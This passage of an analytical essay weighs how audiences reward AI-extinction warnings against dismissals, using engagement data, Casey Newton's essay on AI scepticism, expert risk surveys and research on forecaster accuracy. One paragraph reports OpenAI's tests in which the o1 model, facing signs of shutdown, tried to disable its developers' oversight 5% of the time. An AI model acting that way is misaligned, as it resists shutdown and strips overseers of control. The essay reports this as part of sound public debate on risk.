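A post with 1,000 likes, 200 reposts and 50 quotes, for example, scores 1,475. In a sample of 96 posts, the median score was 1,483 for the business side and 220.5 for the labour side.

The business accounts were much larger, with an average of 6.75 million followers per post against 725,000 for the labour accounts. Bose adjusted for this by dividing each score by the logarithm of the account's followers, and the business side still had 2.69 times the average score. But the logarithm of 6.75 million is only about 17% larger than that of 725,000, so the adjustment barely corrects for an audience nine times the size. Dividing by the number of followers instead gives about 770 points per million followers for business posts and 2,290 for labour posts, which reverses the result. That correction is probably too strong, since large accounts tend to get less engagement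 per follower. When Bose controlled for account size in a regression, the gap was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.056), though the sample was too small to separate the two effects well.

The averages also show that the comparison between capital and labour covers only two chief executives and one journalist. Trung Phan, a technology journalist, has 725,000 followers, the most in the labour group, so that group's average can be 725,000 only if he wrote all 35 of its posts. The business group's figures fit 12 posts by Altman and 49 by Pichai.

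Bose found no such gap with other methods. He searched X for phrases such as "AI productivity gains" and "AI took my job" and collected 392 posts. Average scores were similar on the two sides, and the median was slightly higher for the labour side. He also found no significant difference among 647 posts on Reddit, where posts appear in shared forums and the writer's following matters less. He argues that keyword searches collect too much irrelevant material. That may be true, but their results also depend less on a few famous accounts.

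Even if the gap were reliable, it would provide little evidence about how the public rewards claims about extinction, because the study measured optimism about work. An executive can be optimistic about productivity and still fear superintelligence. Altman has warned of catastrophe, so the popularity of his posts can't count as a reward for dismissing the danger.

### Whether scepticism sells comfort

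Newton offered a different explanation for the appeal of dismissal in *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, published in Platformer in December 2024. He divided critics into those who think AI is "fake and sucks" and those who think it is "real and dangerous". He argued that the first camp takes comfort in the idea that the technology will soon disappear, and so sees no need to plan for a world where it keeps improving.

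Newton gave several reasons to think AI is real. ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users, technology companies planned to spend about $250 billion on infrastructure the next year, and people were using AI to detect tuberculosis and uncover scams. As evidence that AI is dangerous, he cited OpenAI's tests of its o1 model. When the model was given signs that its developers would shut it down for pursuing its goal, it tried to disable their oversight 5% of the time. He added that this was probably no reason to panic, because OpenAI had given the model free rein to misbehave.

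He mainly complained that sceptics kept "staring at the floor of AI's current abilities" while engineers raised the ceiling. He pointed out that GPT-4 had solved the problems Marcus had used to mock earlier models. Marcus told him that developers often train a model on the exact examples critics publish, and that the model can still fail on slight variations of them.

The replies mostly attacked Newton's division into two camps. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus called some of the essay "dead-on" but thought it was among Newton's most poorly considered. The educator Benjamin Riley counted at least nine groups of sceptics, according to Willison (2024). In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, Karpf agreed that AI is real but said the hype is manufactured. In *The phony comforts of useful idiots*, Edward Ongweso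 Jr objected that Newton mentioned the dangers only vaguely. Newton still thought his framing was fair, according to Marcus in *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*.

The sceptics have the stronger argument about categories. Newton admitted that Marcus doesn't quite say AI is fake, yet he made Marcus the main example of people who do. Critics who hedge may lose out in public debate this way, because readers who remember only two camps will assign everyone to one of them.

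That objection doesn't refute Newton's point about comfort, but he offered no evidence that people read sceptics for reassurance. Luu thinks instead that Zitron's readers are already angry about AI and like to cite someone who shares their anger and seems to have numbers to support it. A survey of subscribers could test both explanations. It would also be worth asking readers of extinction warnings the same questions, since people can take comfort in believing that they understand a danger others ignore.

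In September 2026, Newton wrote that AI companies were flawed messengers because people could reasonably accuse them of marketing and of trying to shape regulation. He thought this was why the mainstream had "largely written off existential risk as a fantasy" until Coxon's post. Newton, who disclosed in the column that his fiancé works at Anthropic, was giving an impression, not a measurement. But if he is right, people who dismissed the danger before September were agreeing with most of their audience. They risked less ridicule than people who predicted extinction, but their views were also less newsworthy.

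### Comparing the rewards

Extreme warnings and confident dismissals can both attract large audiences, but nobody has measured the two in the same way, so it is unclear whether one is rewarded more than the other. Zitron has written about AI for nearly three years, and his newsletter has 115,000 subscribers, all of whom chose to receive it. One post by Coxon drew 169 million views in five days, though many may have lasted less than a second. Either man's reward could plausibly count as the greater, depending on whether a speaker wants a steady income or a few days of national attention.

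## What prominence tells about expert opinion and accuracy

Zitron's subscriptions and Coxon's view count measure the attention each man received, not how many experts agree with him. Surveys are a better guide to expert opinion, and in them the typical expert is far from both extremes. In the best-known survey of AI researchers, from October 2023, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome was 5%. Experts who made forecasts in 2026 gave median estimates of 2% to 10% for an AI catastrophe this century, depending on how fast AI improves.

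### What surveyed experts believe

The 2026 forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. In May and June, a standing panel of AI experts estimated the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The table gives their median answers.

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
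|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A catastrophe that kills ten per cent of the world's population, about 800 million people, is far less extreme than extinction and should be more likely. But the question leaves out a future in which people survive and permanently lose control.

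The panel's estimates of a smaller disaster fit poorly with the view that the media have frightened the public, because on this question at least, the public was less worried than the experts. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, said 70%, and members of the public said 35%.

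The best-known figures on extinction itself are older and come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. A random subset were asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 1,321 people answered this version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

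About 15% of the researchers invited took part, so the result could be wrong if worried people were more likely to answer. Grace's *FAQ* gives several reasons to doubt this. The invitation didn't mention risk, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end of the survey. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median answer of 5%, so campaigners can't have produced that figure. Grace's group, AI Impacts, ran the survey again in 2024, but her FAQ still listed the results as "coming soon".

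Her checks don't answer a different objection, that the question itself suggests the danger. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them were written from the "AI-doomer" perspective. Someone who has never considered the subject may write 5% just because it is a small number.

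Wording mattered elsewhere in the survey. Researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same event, but the answers are 69 years apart, so it would be a mistake to treat 5% as a precise measurement.

O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, avoided asking for probabilities. In the summer of 2024 they invited 99,516 authors of AI papers to a survey and kept 4,260 responses, or 4.3%. (Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire.) One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk, compared with 10.6% about malicious use and 5.1% about hype.

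This is consistent with the AI Impacts result, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about fake news, which already exists. Some related answers also fell into other categories, such as alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Including all of them brings the total to at most 12%.

Expert opinion may have become more alarmed since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. People can want a slowdown for many reasons, so this isn't an estimate of extinction risk. But it is a reason not to judge what someone says in late 2026 by what their colleagues thought in 2023.

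### Where the famous estimates fall

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates by eleven well-known people. The estimates are second-hand, taken from Wikipedia, a campaign group and a survey paper.

| Person | Known for | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | Arguing that nobody can permanently control superintelligence | 99.9% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Over 95% |
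| Dan Hendrycks | Directing the Center for AI Safety | Over 80% |
| Holden Karnofsky | Co-founding Open Philanthropy | 50% |
| Paul Christiano | Leading alignment research at OpenAI | 46% |
| Yoshua Bengio | Pioneering AI research; Turing Award | 20% |
| Elon Musk | Founding xAI | 10–30% |
| Dario Amodei | Running Anthropic | 10–25% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Pioneering AI research; Nobel Prize | 10–20% |
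| Vitalik Buterin | Co-founding the cryptocurrency Ethereum | 10% |
| Yann LeCun | Pioneering AI research; Turing Award | Under 0.01% |

They weren't all answering the same question. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Bengio's 20% as the probability that AI "turns out catastrophic". Like Amodei's estimate, that could include disasters that most people survive.

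Hinton, Amodei and Bengio's estimates are above the survey's median, but they are hardly outliers, since between 38% and 51% of researchers gave an estimate of at least 10% and the mean was 16.2%. Less famous specialists have given similar estimates. For example, Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

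Yampolskiy and Yudkowsky are far above the median of 5%, and LeCun is far below it. In percentage points, Yudkowsky is at least 90 from the median and LeCun only 5. Odds allow a fairer comparison, because evidence multiplies the odds of a claim. The median means odds of 1 to 19. Yudkowsky's 95% means 19 to 1, which is 361 times higher, and LeCun's 0.01% means 1 to 9,999, which is about 526 times lower. By this measure, LeCun is roughly as far from the typical researcher as Yudkowsky is.

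Whether someone looks extreme also depends on which experts we compare them with. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI discussed their differences. The worried group, all specialists, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. On the forecasting website Metaculus, users' mean estimate implied about a 3% chance of near or total extinction from AI by 2100, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). Hinton's estimate would be ordinary in the worried group but extreme among the sceptics.

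Experts who know more about AI safety arguments seem to be more concerned about the risks. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 78% of the AI experts it surveyed thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and that the least concerned were the least familiar with basic safety concepts. Studying the arguments may persuade people, or people who already find them persuasive may be more likely to study them.

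### Quoted experts and surveyed experts

Ten of the eleven famous people gave a p(doom) of at least 10%, and their median is 20%, four times the surveyed researchers' median. This is a rough sign that prominent people are more pessimistic than their field. But people who think the risk is negligible rarely quote a number for it, so a list of p(doom) figures leaves most of them out.

No published study appears to have compared the estimates of experts whom journalists quote with those of surveyed experts. O'Donovan and colleagues believe that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate, and Tech Brew (2025) quoted them as saying that researchers' wide range of views is "drowned out". They surveyed researchers but did not count the voices in the public debate. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) come closer to such a comparison in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. They found that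 the vast majority of the panel's forecasts were for much slower progress than AI company leaders suggest when they warn of imminent superintelligence. But those forecasts concern the speed of progress, and a company leader can expect superintelligence soon without expecting it to kill anyone.

Lex Fridman's listeners don't seem to hear much from people who are undecided about existential risk from AI. *Why They Disagree* identified 209 conclusions about existential risk in his interviews, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 (8%) neutral. O'Donovan and colleagues report that when Bao and co-authors surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, about 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because someone who sees both isn't necessarily neutral about extinction, and one guest can supply several conclusions.

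Selection alone could produce a large gap. Suppose that, of 1,000 experts, 100 have high estimates of the risk, 600 have moderate estimates and 300 have very low ones. Suppose also that producers and reporters give airtime to 10% of the first group, 2% of the second and 4% of the third.

| Estimate | Experts | Share of experts | Chance of airtime | Voices heard | Share of voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
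| High | 100 | 10% | 10% | 10 | 29% |
| Middling | 600 | 60% | 2% | 12 | 35% |
| Very low | 300 | 30% | 4% | 12 | 35% |

The high group has almost tripled its share although nobody has changed their view. The very low group has gained a little, and the middle group has lost nearly half its share. If the three groups' estimates are 80%, 5% and 0%, the mean estimate is 11% among the experts and 25% among the voices. The median is 5% among both, so a listener who took the median of the voices' estimates would have got the experts' median right.

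A reader who knew the chances of airtime could undo the distortion by dividing each group's voices by its chance:

10/0.10 = 100, 12/0.02 = 600, 12/0.04 = 300

That recovers the original numbers. The reader needs only the ratio of the chances, which is 5 to 1 to 2. Dividing the numbers of voices by 5, 1 and 2 gives 2, 12 and 6, which are 10%, 60% and 30% of the total.

Looking up a survey is easier than correcting for producers' choices. In real life, readers would have to guess the ratio. If they thought producers chose 5% of the high group instead of 10%, they would wrongly conclude that 18% of experts had high estimates. They would also need to count each person only once. If each of the ten pessimists appeared five times and everyone else appeared once, pessimists would make 68% of the appearances. No correction can account for a group that never gets on air.

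### Famous forecasters

The most famous evidence suggests that editors and producers don't pick the people with the best judgement. If they did, prominent speakers could be worth hearing even if they were unrepresentative. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he found that the experts most in demand tended to be more overconfident and less accurate than their obscure colleagues. Those who explained everything with one big idea did particularly badly, but they gave the confident, simple answers that make good television.

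People who repeat this finding seldom mention how strong the correlation is, and a weak one tells us little about any one person. If the correlation between fame and accuracy were −0.2, for example, the more famous of two experts would be the less accurate one about 56% of the time. That would be a reason not to treat fame as a qualification, but a poor reason to reject Hinton's or LeCun's estimate.

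Tetlock's experts mostly made forecasts about governments and economies that he could check within a few years. Forecasting a technology that doesn't exist yet may take different skills. His result also applies equally to famous people who confidently dismiss the danger and famous people who predict doom.

Being little known doesn't make experts accurate about AI either. Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers in 2022 and 2023 about when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task. The 2023 estimate was 13 years earlier than the 2022 one. A shift that large in one year suggests that at least one of the two forecasts was poor. We can use the middle of expert opinion to identify people with unusual views, but those people are sometimes right.

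### People who called the last surprise

News programmes often introduce a guest as the person who predicted the last crash. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that such a success can be a sign of poor judgement. They tested this in two laboratory experiments and on economists' forecasts in *The Wall Street Journal*. Economists who had correctly predicted extreme outcomes were less accurate overall. In an article from Warwick Business School, Denrell gives the example of Sung Won Sohn, one of the few who foresaw a burst of high inflation. Sohn attributed his forecast partly to a Californian jeans maker who couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the two previous rounds, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

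NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that forecasters who use all the available information seldom predict extreme outcomes, because such outcomes are rare. People who overreact to a hunch predict them often, so when one happens, they are more likely to have predicted it.

Suppose 80 of 100 economists are careful and 20 are reckless. The reckless ones predict a crash half the time, whatever the evidence, so in a normal year half of them are wrong. The careful ones predict a crash 5% of the time when one is coming and 1% of the time when it isn't. When a crash comes, ten reckless economists and four careful ones have predicted it. So about 71% of the economists who predicted the crash are reckless, although only a fifth of the profession is.

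Critics of AI warnings can use this argument against someone who became famous for one lucky call, but it is weaker against a prediction of extinction. Calling a prediction reckless requires some idea of how rare the predicted outcome is. Economists can estimate this for inflation from decades of figures, but there are no past cases of superintelligence from which to estimate the chance of catastrophe. If the true chance were 50%, a person who predicted catastrophe wouldn't be overreacting.

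No one has yet correctly predicted an AI catastrophe, so listeners have to judge speakers on related predictions, such as how quickly AI would improve. Denrell thinks even two successful bold predictions are more likely to reflect luck than skill. A long series of specific forecasts would be better evidence, particularly if the forecaster had published the failures too. But someone could be excellent at predicting AI test scores and have no special insight into whether a superhuman system would turn against people.

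People who predict safety have the opposite problem, because their record stays perfect until a catastrophe happens. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 1% a year, someone who predicted every January that the year would pass without one would have a 90% chance of being right ten years in a row. If it were 0.01% a year, they would have a 99.9% chance. Ten safe years are therefore only about 1.1 times as likely at the lower risk, so they are very weak evidence that the risk is that low.

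### When the deadline passes

Speakers ought to lose some of their audience when a prediction fails, but the best-known cases show little sign of this. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky argued that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and would probably wipe out humanity by default. That didn't happen, and 15 years after the deadline he had a bestseller about extinction from AI. But he had few followers to lose in 1999, and he later disowned everything he wrote before 2002. Someone with a large following who made such a prediction today, and stood by it, might lose more of their audience.

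Zitron is a comparable case on the other side. In an early 2024 essay about whether the world had reached "peak AI", he suggested that the technology might never do much more than it already did. AI has improved a great deal since then, but his newsletter's audience kept growing. It might have grown faster if he had been right, though many readers probably came for his attacks on the industry's finances.

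The biologist Paul Ehrlich is the classic example from outside AI. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), he warned that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. In 1980 he bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over the next decade. Simon thought human ingenuity would keep resources plentiful. All five metals became cheaper after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich paid Simon $576 in 1990. That same year, Ehrlich received a MacArthur fellowship and the Crafoord Prize, one of the highest honours in ecology. The judges may have been honouring his scientific research rather than his failed warning. Metal prices also fluctuate widely, and Ehrlich would have won the same bet in many other decades.

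All three men are famous, which is why people still discuss their mistakes. Speakers who lost their audience after a failed prediction are much harder to find, so these three cases may understate how much of an audience a failed prediction can lose. A fair test would start with a list of dated predictions, both alarming and reassuring, and compare how audiences changed after the deadline for speakers who were wrong and for similar speakers who were right. Researchers could begin collecting the data now. Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan comes due on 1 January 2030, at about the time when Coxon's warning about the end of the decade can also be checked.
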